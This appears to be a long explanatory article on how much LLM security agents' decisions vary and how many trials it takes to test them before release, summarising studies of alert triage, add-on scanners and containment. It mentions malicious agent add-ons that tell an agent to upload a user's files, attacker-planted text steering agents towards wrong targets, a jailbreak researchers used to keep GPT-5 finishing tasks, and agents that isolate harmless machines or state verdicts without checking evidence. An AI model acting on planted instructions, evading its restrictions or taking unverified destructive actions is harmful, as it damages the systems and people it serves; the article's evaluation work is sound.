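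Models succeeded 90% of the time on the tasks where their tool sequences were most consistent, compared with 61% on the rest. Variation in the details of the tool calls had no clear link with success, apparently because much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. This may not hold in security work, where the time range of a log search can determine whether the agent sees the intruder. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

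Longer investigations give an agent more chances to diverge. If each of ten steps had a 5% chance of going differently from usual, about 40% of runs would leave the usual path at least once (1 − 0.95^10). Many of those runs would still end with the same verdict, since an agent can often find the same evidence by another route. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani and Chong, 2026) introduces a score that estimates at each step how much two runs from the same point will eventually disagree. The paper's method improved agents' progress on tasks in all eight combinations of model and benchmark tested, which suggests that at least some of the variation is harmful.

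### Wording, order and missing evidence

All of the variation described so far can occur with identical data, but in real work the data also differs, and some of it is ambiguous, like the ticket for "the storage servers". Ambiguity can also increase the variation from chance. In Yagubyan's tests, vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered the consistency of the details from 0.72 to 0.52. One likely reason is that several interpretations have similar probabilities, so chance has more influence on which one the model picks. An agent may therefore be more consistent at a company whose staff write precise tickets than at one whose staff write vague ones, even if both use the same model.

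Some changes to a request affect a model's answer without changing the request's meaning. Yagubyan cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues that found large swings in models' performance after superficial changes to a request's formatting. Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the order of worked examples in a request also affects performance. Those studies used older models and did not involve security alerts, so they are only a reason to check whether an agent's verdict changes when a log search lists the newest entries first instead of the oldest.

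The agent may also treat the same alert differently when evidence is missing. If the login records arrive late or the company does not keep them, the agent cannot find the unfamiliar address. The workflow, meaning the steps and tools that the developers have built around the model, also determines what the agent sees.

A workflow can have a large effect on a model's verdicts. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They first gave four models an alert and a summary of the network logs, and none of the models recognised any of the malicious cases. They then put the same models into a workflow in which one model chose from a set of prepared log searches, another summarised the results and a third gave a verdict or asked for more evidence.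 With this workflow, the models recognised 93% of the malicious cases on average.

Help Net Security credits the workflow's structure, but the workflow also let the models read log entries that the summary had left out, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The experiment covered only one attack scenario. GPT-5-mini recognised every malicious case but labelled every harmless case "uncertain", so a person would still have had to review all the false alarms.

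### Would a deterministic agent be testable like a rule?

If a vendor removes all random variation by fixing the model version, the seed and the order of the arithmetic, the agent always makes the same decision when given the same alert and the same data. A team can then replay a decision after an incident, or change the agent's instructions and see exactly which decisions change on a set of stored alerts.

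The vendor still could not test the agent as thoroughly as CrowdStrike could have tested its template with 21 tests. An agent reads tickets, emails and logs that people and programs can write in countless ways, and nobody knows how to sort these inputs into a few classes so that the agent always treats all the inputs in a class alike. Even if their wording stays the same, ten log entries can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, more than the roughly two million combinations of fields in CrowdStrike's template.

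Testing an agent with one wording of a ticket may not predict its decision even for a similar wording. In the example from Qi and colleagues, rounding alone changed one score by 0.125, which was enough to reverse the choice between two tokens. Replacing "the storage servers" with the machine's name probably shifts the scores by much more. When the evidence is closely balanced, a deterministic agent might isolate the server every time with one version of the ticket and close the alert every time with the other.

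A process can be deterministic and still be unpredictable from examples. A hash function, which computes a short fingerprint for any file, is an extreme case. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, so knowing the fingerprints of a million files doesn't help you guess the next. Agents are far more regular and usually treat similar alerts similarly, which is why testing them on old alerts is informative. That regularity comes from what the model has learned, and fixing the random seed does not add to it.

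Fixing the seed can make a test less informative. If an agent would close the file-server alert with 70% of seeds and isolate the server with the other 30%, a test with a single seed shows only one decision. The vendor would not learn that the decision was close, or that a slightly different ticket might reverse it. The vendor could find this out by running the same alert with many seeds, and could still replay any run that went wrong.

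Random processes can also be tested if they are repeated enough times. No one can predict a single roll of a die, but a fair die rolled 6,000 times should show about 1,000 sixes, and 1,200 would be strong evidence that the die was loaded. For language models, Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend doing many runs with random sampling, if there is enough computing power, and reporting the average accuracy with error bars.

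Some guarantees hold whichever tokens the software draws. For example, an agent whose tools can only read data, like the university's, cannot isolate a server.

For everything else, a vendor has to estimate an error rate from a sample of alerts. Making the agent deterministic would reduce the number of runs needed for each alert, but it would not make the sample more representative. The estimate could still be wrong for a company whose tickets and logs differ from those in the test.

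## How much do security agents' decisions vary, and how often are they wrong?

In tests published in 2026, error rates for security agents ranged from about 2% to more than 80%, depending on the task, the model and the workflow. These rates include both noise, which is error that changes between runs on the same alert, and bias, which is error that most runs repeat.

Whether an agent's error is noise or bias depends on the alert's difficulty, which is the probability that a fresh run of the agent gets that alert wrong. Suppose an agent wrongly closes one alert in 30% of runs and another in 95%. The first error is noise, and taking the majority verdict of three runs would reduce the error rate to about 22%. The second is bias, and the same vote would raise the error rate to more than 99%.

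### Stable scores, changing verdicts

Some of the best measurements of noise come from tests of scanners that check add-ons for agents. An add-on, or "skill", is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people share through public hubs. A malicious one might tell the agent to upload the user's files to a stranger. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, November 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless add-ons from seven collections. Two of the scanners use only fixed rules, two can combine rules with a language model, and two are agents that open and search the files themselves.

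Deciding whether to block an add-on is simpler than deciding how to respond to an alert. But the files stay the same between runs, so any change in the verdict comes from chance rather than context.

Yang and colleagues ran each of the four model-based scanners three times, always with the same model, Qwen3.6. They scored each run by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of blocked add-ons that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious add-ons that the scanner blocks. A perfect scanner scores 1.

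F1 barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less in 23 of the 28 combinations of scanner and collection. Yet the share of add-ons whose verdict changed at least once in three runs ranged from 1.2% to 64.3%. On a collection of 167 add-ons from public hubs, the F1 of NVIDIA's skillspector had a standard deviation of only 0.016, but the scanner's verdict changed on 42.2% of the add-ons.

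This is possible because errors can swap places. Here is an invented example:

| Add-on | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (malicious) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| B (malicious) | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| C (malicious) | Blocked | Missed | Blocked |
| D (malicious) | Blocked | Blocked | Missed |
| E (harmless) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| F (harmless) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
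| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Every run misses two of the four malicious add-ons and blocks nothing harmless, so precision is always 1 and recall is always 0.5. The agent misses A every time, which is bias. Its verdicts on B, C and D change between runs, so its misses on those three are noise. Because the F1 score is the same in every run, F1 scores alone could not separate bias from noise, even after a hundred runs.

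Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict across three runs on 64.3% of the add-ons. That is close to the 75% expected from a scanner that decided by coin toss, since three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The collection was unusually hard because its harmless add-ons all looked suspicious enough for an earlier study to have labelled them malicious. Yang and colleagues had also turned off the model's reasoning for this scanner because each check took too long. A single serious finding blocks an add-on, so the verdict can flip if that finding appears in one run but not the next.

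Cisco's skill-scanner varied the least, changing its verdict on 1.2% to 16.3% of add-ons. One likely reason is that its model can add to the findings of its fixed rules but cannot remove any, so an add-on that the rules block stays blocked on every run. Even so, Yang and colleagues cite a report that this scanner changed its verdict on 14% of add-ons over five runs at a temperature of zero.

### What rules miss every time

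A scanner that uses only rules has no noise, so all its errors are bias. The hub ClawHub has a scanner of this kind that missed 820 of the 886 malicious add-ons, and it would miss the same 820 again tomorrow. In the results from Yang and colleagues, the ranges cover three models (Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4):

| Scanner | Method | Malicious add-ons blocked | Harmless add-ons blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
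| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules only | 7% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules only | 85% | 50% |
| skill-scanner | Rules only | 36% | 12% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and model | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| skillspector | Rules only | 52% | 17% |
| skillspector | Rules and model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | 92–95% | 6–31% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | 80–88% | 7–14% |

Rules mostly failed on attacks that their authors had not anticipated or that were written in ordinary English instead of code. In one collection of plain-English attacks, skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious add-ons with its rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6 added. skillscan-security, which uses only rules, did much better than the other rule sets, but it also blocked half of the harmless add-ons.

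Models have biases too. In 64% to 90% of each model-based scanner's misses, the scanner found the malicious content but then dismissed it or rated it too mild to block. For example, skill-vetter often dismissed an instruction to run an outside script because the add-on's own files contained no harmful code.

Better instructions can correct some of these errors. In another test with GPT-5.4, skill-vetter wrongly blocked an average of 66 of 150 harmless add-ons. After the researchers rewrote its instructions to address the recurring causes of error, it blocked 9. The new instructions improved the average F1 in eight of nine such tests.

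*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) introduces a tool that uses rules and a model to find endless loops in agents' code. In three runs, the rules picked out the same 340 candidates, but the model that filtered them reported 74, 73 and 70 alerts, covering 68, 64 and 60 real faults. The number of real faults found fell by eight between the first run and the last, although the number of alerts fell by only four.

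### Four models that acted too readily

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether agents take the right actions during an attack. In each simulated incident, an intruder sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The agent reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a computer, block a domain or reset an account, whereas a scanner can only allow or block a file. The agent has 15 steps before the incident ends. Some of the evidence includes text the attacker planted to steer the agent towards the wrong target.

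In January 2026, Barnes reported results for four models on 40 incidents each. The containment scores depend on the agents' actions, not on what they wrote in their reports.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrongful action | Wrongful action, among incidents with containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
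| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

According to Barnes, every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, but the models often also acted against something harmless. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of incidents with a wrongful action, mainly because it acted in fewer incidents. When it did, it was about as likely as DeepSeek 3.2 to act against something harmless. It took no containment action in 15 of the 40 incidents. Each involved a real intruder, but the scoring does not penalise inaction.

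The four models' shared tendency to overreact is a bias. Chance could make one model unusually aggressive over 40 incidents, but it is very unlikely to push four separately trained models so far in the same direction. Running the test again would probably produce similar rates. The test itself may be part of the cause. Every model's instructions listed all the containment tools with examples of their use, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

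Barnes reports no repeated runs of the same incident, so we mostly cannot tell from the results which incidents go wrong every time. GPT-5.2 is a partial exception. If its true average difficulty is 82.5%, at least 65% of the incidents must have a difficulty above one half, which means most runs of those incidents would include a wrongful action.

Decisions may also vary with how realistic the evidence is. While developing the simulator, Barnes noticed that models were less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic details about where it came from. A test that omits such details might therefore make an agent look more cautious than it would be in practice.

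All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may act less readily. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated automatic containment and found that 2 of 16 actions a day hit harmless look-alikes. Its set-up was too different for a direct comparison.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on disk copies from ten compromised computers. The best model, Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and planned fixes for every problem on any of the computers. The models usually found the problems that alerts pointed to, but often missed hidden ones and proposed only the first obvious fix.

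This is almost the opposite of overreaction, and it is also a bias, since it recurred across models. But Wang and colleagues graded written reports and plans, so their results do not show whether the newer models would isolate the wrong machine if they could.

### The right tool on the wrong server

In many wrongful actions, the agent uses a suitable tool on the wrong target. The target is one of the tool call's arguments, which are the details the agent supplies, such as a server's name. In the office tasks described earlier, all six models were more consistent in their choice of tools than in their choice of arguments. Over the 1,140 runs, GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent on both measures, scoring 0.92 out of 1 for tools and 0.81 for arguments, while Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.71 for tools.

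There are two reasons to doubt that differences in arguments would be as harmless in response actions as they apparently were in those tasks.

The measure Yagubyan uses treats all arguments alike. For two calls to the same tool, it divides the number of argument values the calls share by the number of distinct values across both. Suppose a tool takes three arguments: the server to isolate, the duration and a written reason. Two calls that differ only in the wording of the reason share two of four distinct values, so they score 0.5. Two calls that differ only in the server also score 0.5, although the change in wording is harmless and the change of server could take a payroll system offline.

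The other reason is that many of the office requests supplied the important arguments. One asked for a 30-minute design review with Bob on 2 March at 2 p.m., so the agent only had to copy the details. An agent investigating an attack has to work out the right server from the evidence, and it may not check its choice. In Barnes's tests, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had looked up trusted evidence about the target.

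A consistency test for response agents should therefore compare the targets of their actions separately from the wording. If an agent chooses to isolate a server in all ten runs but names two different servers across those runs, its tool choice is consistent, but it has probably picked the wrong machine in at least some of them.

### Attacks closed as harmless

The Oslo experiment described earlier is one of the few that can separate noise from bias in alert triage. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) ran each of four models 100 times on each of only two cases. Each case was half an hour of logs from the same web server, one during an attack and the other when no attack was under way.

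Without the workflow of prepared log searches, every model missed the attack on all 100 runs, so these errors were entirely bias. With the workflow, three of the four models recognised the attack on more than 90% of runs, so their remaining errors were noise. On the harmless case, 2 of 400 runs were wrong, not counting GPT-5-mini's "uncertain" verdicts. These results show how difficult the two cases are, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often the agent would be wrong on a typical day.

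*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested many more alerts, but ran each approach only once per alert. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack. Of the 1,247 alerts tested, 225 came from the attack. The agents all used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but investigated in five ways. The simplest could make up to three searches before giving a verdict. Others searched step by step, reviewed their own decisions, or took a majority vote of three investigations.

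These agents wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, and the simplest approach did best. The majority vote missed 54.2%. This suggests many of the misses came from bias, since voting should have helped if they had mostly come from noise. All five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts and caught the same 32. Results for the remaining 167 depended on the approach or on chance, and one run of each approach is not enough to separate the two.

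Many of the misses occurred when none of an agent's searches returned any records. The agent usually then closed the alert, as though an empty result meant that nothing had happened. The agent that searched step by step closed 98.6% of the attack alerts in these cases, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Differences in arguments, such as the time range of a search, can therefore be harmful even when the agent only reads logs.

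One agent that reviewed the evidence again to check its own decisions corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. Tsegai and colleagues then designed a workflow called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA also requires more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, the share of missed attacks fell to 3.1%. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to an analyst, slightly more than the 18.0% of alerts that came from the attack.

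The improvement suggests that much of the bias came from the workflow rather than the model. However, the test was easier than the number of alerts suggests. Two detection rules had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, although nobody could have known to do this without seeing the answers. On a different staged attack, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

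Agents can do much better when they do not have to find the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the relevant traffic. GPT-5 classified 132 correctly and missed three attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made eight errors, seven of them false alarms. GPT-5 may be more prone to missing attacks and Claude to raising false alarms, but with so few errors and one run per alert, the difference could be noise.

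GPT-5 had another problem that its accuracy does not reflect. It triggered policy-violation errors, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to make sure it finished every scenario. A company's agent with the same errors might stop partway through an investigation.

Jajodia and colleagues also tested longer investigations, in which the best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of 25 incidents. They repeated these investigations three times with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The scores were mostly stable, though GPT-4o's varied more on harder tasks, and the models did not always use the same commands for similar questions. As with the add-on scanners, similar scores do not show that the models got the same questions wrong each time.

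Human analysts also make mistakes. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with 794 test cases, an agent correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms, which is within the 70–80% range reported for people.

None of these studies measures how often an agent takes wrongful actions on a working company's systems, or how much of that error is noise. Measuring this would require a large sample of real alerts, many runs on each one, and a record of every action the agent chose and its target. Eilertsen and colleagues repeated their runs often enough but on only two cases, while Barnes recorded actions only in simulated incidents. None of the studies systematically reworded or reordered an alert's evidence and reran the agent, so the size of context variation in security work remains largely unknown.

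## How many trials does it take to test an agent before release?

To show that an agent takes wrongful actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, a vendor needs about 30,000 trials with no wrongful actions. In each trial, the agent handles an alert for which the vendor already knows the right response. CrowdStrike could have tested its template with 21 tests because a rule that passes a test will pass it again in the same circumstances. An agent that handles the file-server alert correctly once may get it wrong on the next run, so testing can only establish an upper limit on how often the agent fails.

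### The rule of three

Suppose an agent takes a wrongful action in a share *p* of its decisions, and the trials are independent of each other. One trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that probability is below 5%, an agent this bad would very likely have made a mistake during the test, and a tester who saw none can rule it out. The highest rate that the tester can't rule out is the one for which

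(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean trials the upper limit is about 1%, and after 30,000 (29,956 by the exact formula) it is about 1 in 10,000. The confidence level is 95% because an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit would still have a 5% chance of passing by luck.

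A short run of successes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, so an agent that gets a quarter of its decisions wrong could look the same as a perfect one. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of the eleventh trial failing would still be only 1 in 12. Showing that a failure rate is no higher than one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

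A limit of 1 in 10,000 isn't especially strict, since an agent that handles 2,000 alerts a day at that rate would take a wrongful action about every five days. An agent has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the vendor allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The vendor can plan for some errors, but the test then needs more trials, about 47,000 to allow one error and 63,000 to allow two.

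The rate of wrongful closures is harder to bound because they can only happen on alerts about real attacks, which are scarce. The four-day test by Tsegai and colleagues had 225 such alerts. An agent that caught all 225 could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.3%, even if we treat the alerts as independent.

### A canary group of decisions

A vendor can also release a new agent version to a small group first, as with rules. The earlier canary formula applies, with decisions counted instead of machines. Channel File 291 crashed any affected machine at the next named-pipe event, but an agent with a new fault may handle hundreds of alerts correctly before the fault appears.

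| Share of decisions with the fault | Chance that it appears in 100 decisions | In 1,000 | In 3,000 | In 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 26% | 95% |

A fault that affects 0.1% of decisions would be absent from a canary group of 100 decisions more than nine times out of ten. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the vendor needs 2,995 decisions. Reviewers also have to recognise the error, so if they spot only half of the wrongful actions, the vendor needs about 6,000 decisions, twice as many.

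Seeing one error is also not enough to blame the new version, because the old version made errors too. Suppose the old version took a wrongful action in 0.1% of decisions and the vendor wants to know whether the new one does so in 0.2%. The number of decisions needed from each version is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has got worse, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With these rates, *n* is about 18,500. That many decisions would produce about 18 errors from the old version and 37 from the new one, and a smaller sample would leave too much room for luck. A canary group that handles 100 alerts a day would need six months, by which time the vendor may well have changed the agent again.

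Larger error rates take fewer trials to compare. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 0.5% rate takes 3,679 trials per version, although 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that a single version fails less than 1% of the time. Vendors can also run both versions on the same stored alerts, which usually takes fewer trials because it removes the variation caused by some alerts being harder than others.

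### More alerts or more runs?

If a vendor has only 100 good test alerts, running each one 100 times provides much less evidence than running 10,000 different alerts once each, because runs on the same alert tend to go right or wrong together.

The within-alert correlation measures how strongly the results of runs on the same alert tend to agree. It is 0 if every alert has the same difficulty, so that an error on one run doesn't help predict the result of the next run on that alert. It is 1 if the agent gets each alert either always right or always wrong. With *m* runs per alert and a correlation of *ρ*, the standard correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 100 runs per alert and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 198 independent trials.

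| Runs on each of 100 alerts | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 160 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 |

However many times the vendor repeats these alerts, the equivalent never exceeds 200. (Kaur warns that the correction is an approximation and that testers shouldn't put the corrected number into an exact formula for the upper limit.)

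A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents, at least outside security. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents on two sets of research and reasoning questions, usually 64 times per question, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. On the hardest questions, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, which was also far more accurate. If better models are generally more consistent, repeated runs will add even less information as models improve.

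If the total number of runs is fixed, it is therefore better to test more alerts with fewer runs each. Mustahsan and colleagues find that dividing 400 runs among 100 tasks, with four runs each, gives a 68% smaller standard error than dividing them among 10 tasks, with 40 runs each. Their example assumes that tasks differ in difficulty more than their own results suggest, but the reduction would still be about 65% if the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5.

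Repeated runs also help show how difficult a particular alert is. If the agent gets an alert wrong 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have a 3% chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a similar correlation to decide how many runs each configuration of an agent needs before its average score is reliable. With a correlation of 0.5, reaching the usual reliability target of 0.8 takes four runs.

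Different alerts can also be too alike. If a vendor writes 25 variations on each of 40 invented attacks, even a correlation of 0.1 within each group would make the 1,000 alerts equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

None of these corrections helps if the test alerts differ from the alerts customers get. Suppose an agent isolates the wrong machine only when a contractor's account is involved. A test set with no contractors would miss this fault however large it was, but a company that relies on contractors would see it often. As Kaur points out, a test with no errors puts no upper limit on the error rate in use unless the tester has some reason to think that the test inputs are similar to the real ones.

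### AgentAssay and early stopping

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) describes an open-source tool that uses this kind of calculation as a release check. Developers choose a minimum pass rate, and the tool runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and a person decides whether to release the agent.

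For example, suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 trials. Its observed rate is 90%, but the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It would still be inconclusive after 90 passes in 100 trials. With 180 passes in 200, the bottom of the interval rises just above 85%, so the agent passes the test.

Bhardwaj estimates that a test with 50 scenarios and 100 runs of each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15. At those prices, 30,000 trials would cost $150,000 to $450,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost only about 29 cents per 100 runs because the agents did short tasks such as routing a support ticket. A SOC agent that makes many log searches would probably cost much more per run than that, though perhaps less than $5.

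The tool saves money partly by stopping early. It uses a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each run, the test updates a score that compares how well two hypotheses, such as pass rates of 90% and 80%, explain the results so far. It stops when the score strongly favours one of them. The stopping thresholds account for the repeated checking. A tester who watched an ordinary confidence interval and stopped as soon as it looked good would pass too many bad agents.

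In the experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a 78% reduction. The paper also reports a 100% reduction for the full system, which judges recorded runs instead of making new ones. Recorded runs can answer questions about the version of the agent that produced them, but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, they can't show whether a new version is worse, because no recordings of it exist yet.

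The experiments are also weak evidence that the tool catches faults. Every agent passed every trial, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. The reported detection rate of 86% is for changes in behaviour, such as changes in the length of answers or the pattern of steps. Bhardwaj had not yet finished the experiments with deliberately planted faults. The tool's usual margin of 10 percentage points is also a thousand times larger than an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

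An agent that makes no errors still needs all 30,000 trials, even with early stopping. If a test passed agents after 10,000 clean trials, an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 37% of the time. Early stopping saves trials by rejecting bad agents sooner. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 100 will probably make several mistakes in its first 500 trials, and the vendor can stop there. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying software that controls simulated robots, similarly recommends starting small and adding trials only while certification still looks feasible.

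A better way to reduce the number of trials is to prove that some errors cannot happen. Suppose an agent has permission to isolate only one machine in ten, and alerts are spread evenly across machines. Nine-tenths of its decisions then can't lead to a wrongful isolation. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, the vendor only has to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 on the remaining tenth, which takes about 3,000 clean trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies the same reasoning to ordinary programs. If the cases that haven't been proved safe are rare enough, the vendor doesn't need to sample.

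### When the choices are close

Vendors may also want to know which of several actions works best, for example whether an agent should retry a failed search or hand the case to another agent. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how many runs it takes to certify that one action is better than the rest. The researchers simulated outcomes with known success rates, so they could check whether each certificate was correct.

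When the best action's success rate was 40 percentage points higher than the second-best action's, the method certified the best action in 40.5% of cases after 64 runs per action and in 97.9% after 128. When the gap was 6 points, the method certified the best action less than 0.1% of the time, even after 512 runs per action. It never certified the wrong action.

This follows from the method's safety margin. With three actions and a 5% error limit, the observed gap after 512 runs must exceed about 14 points. The required gap falls to 6 points only after about 2,700 runs per action. The margin is wide because the method relies on very few assumptions about the outcomes. An ordinary comparison of two actions with success rates of 50% and 56% would need about 850 runs of each, still far more than most agent tests include.

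Xu and colleagues also found that test results can be consistent even when the agent keeps failing. They repeatedly tried three recovery actions on 12 tasks that agents had already failed. When each round tried each action once, two independent rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The rounds agreed because every action had failed, so they all tied for best. A vendor that reports how often its agent repeats a decision should therefore also report how often the decision is right.

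### Tests that don't need the right answer

Experts have to label each test alert before anyone can count errors, and labeling 30,000 alerts is expensive. Two kinds of test avoid this expense by checking something other than the verdict.

A property test checks a condition that should hold on every run, such as "never isolate a domain controller without evidence about it". A domain controller is the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network, so isolating it can lock everyone out. A short program can check each run's record for a log search about that machine before the order to isolate it. In Barnes's simulated incidents, about half or fewer of the containment actions would have passed such a test. Property tests also work on recorded runs, so AgentAssay's claim that the check is free is fair here.

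The security company Elastic uses a similar rule when it compares models for its agent. If a model gives a plausible answer without making the tool calls the task requires, it can score at most 6 out of 10. Elastic introduced the rule because models sometimes state that a file is malicious or clean without looking it up.

But an agent can search the logs, misread them and still isolate the domain controller. A search that returns nothing would also satisfy a carelessly written condition. The condition in the example also doesn't catch wrongful closures, since an agent that never isolates anything always passes. And if the condition holds on all of 1,000 test runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three.

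A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, the tester rewords the maintenance ticket or reverses the order of the log entries, and expects the agent to choose the same action. The tester doesn't need to know which action is right. Metamorphic tests are the most direct way to measure context variation.

If the agent isolates the server on 30% of runs whatever the wording, one run with each wording will still produce different decisions 42% of the time by chance. The tester therefore has to compare isolation rates over many runs. Distinguishing a 30% rate from a 40% rate takes about 280 runs with each wording, at the same error levels as before.

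Metamorphic tests miss errors that appear both before and after the change. An agent that always isolates the server will pass every rewording test, even if isolating it is always wrong. Testers can catch this by changing something that should affect the decision. If they remove the login from the unfamiliar address, the agent should isolate the server less often. Testers also have to check that the new wording means the same thing. Replacing "the storage servers" with the file server's name removes a real ambiguity, so a different decision may be reasonable. Finally, testers can only try the changes they think of.

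Elastic's comparison shows how far current practice is from the numbers above. Each model gets 21 prompts, with a clear, a realistic and an ambiguous request for each of seven tasks, all based on one invented intrusion. The tests are otherwise careful. The agent uses live tools, the system records every call, and the judges aren't told which model they are grading. But even if the prompts were independent and a model handled all 21 perfectly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 13%. This is adequate for helping customers choose a model, which is Elastic's purpose, but it would be a poor basis for letting the agent isolate servers on its own.

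### Nobody tests human analysts this way

Requiring an agent to be tested on 30,000 alerts with known answers may seem unfair, since no employer tests a new analyst this way before letting them work. People also misjudge many false alarms, so a strict standard could keep out an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would assist.

The objection is a good reason to compare agents with people, and such comparisons can be fairly small. If analysts get 25% of alerts wrong and an agent gets 15% wrong, about 200 alerts for each are enough to detect the difference. Both should handle the same alerts, and someone other than the analysts has to decide the correct answers.

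However, an average over 200 alerts is almost useless for measuring rare and serious errors, which matter more for an agent than for an analyst because an agent makes so many more decisions. The university's analysts typically spend 13 minutes on an alert, so one analyst would need more than three years to handle 30,000. An agent that serves many customers might handle that many in a day, so an error that one analyst would make once in three years could happen every day.

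Employers also have more than a test score to go on when they judge a new analyst. People's mistakes are fairly familiar, so employers can assume that someone who understands why a domain controller matters will be careful with all of them. It is less clear when they can assume this of an agent, which may handle a difficult investigation well and then treat an empty search result as proof that nothing happened.

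A company could stop requiring approval for an agent's actions after enough good decisions, much as people usually earn authority through supervised work. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that such a record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the approved cases may be neither independent nor typical of later ones. They also show how often the agent fails under review, but the company needs to know how often it fails without review. Even if the company had established a failure rate of at most 0.5%, an agent failing at that rate would still fail about five times in 1,000 unsupervised actions.

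The university SOC leaves the choice of response to its more experienced analysts. A company could limit an agent in the same way by requiring a few hundred trials before the agent may quarantine a suspicious email, which staff can easily restore, and many thousands before it may isolate a domain controller.

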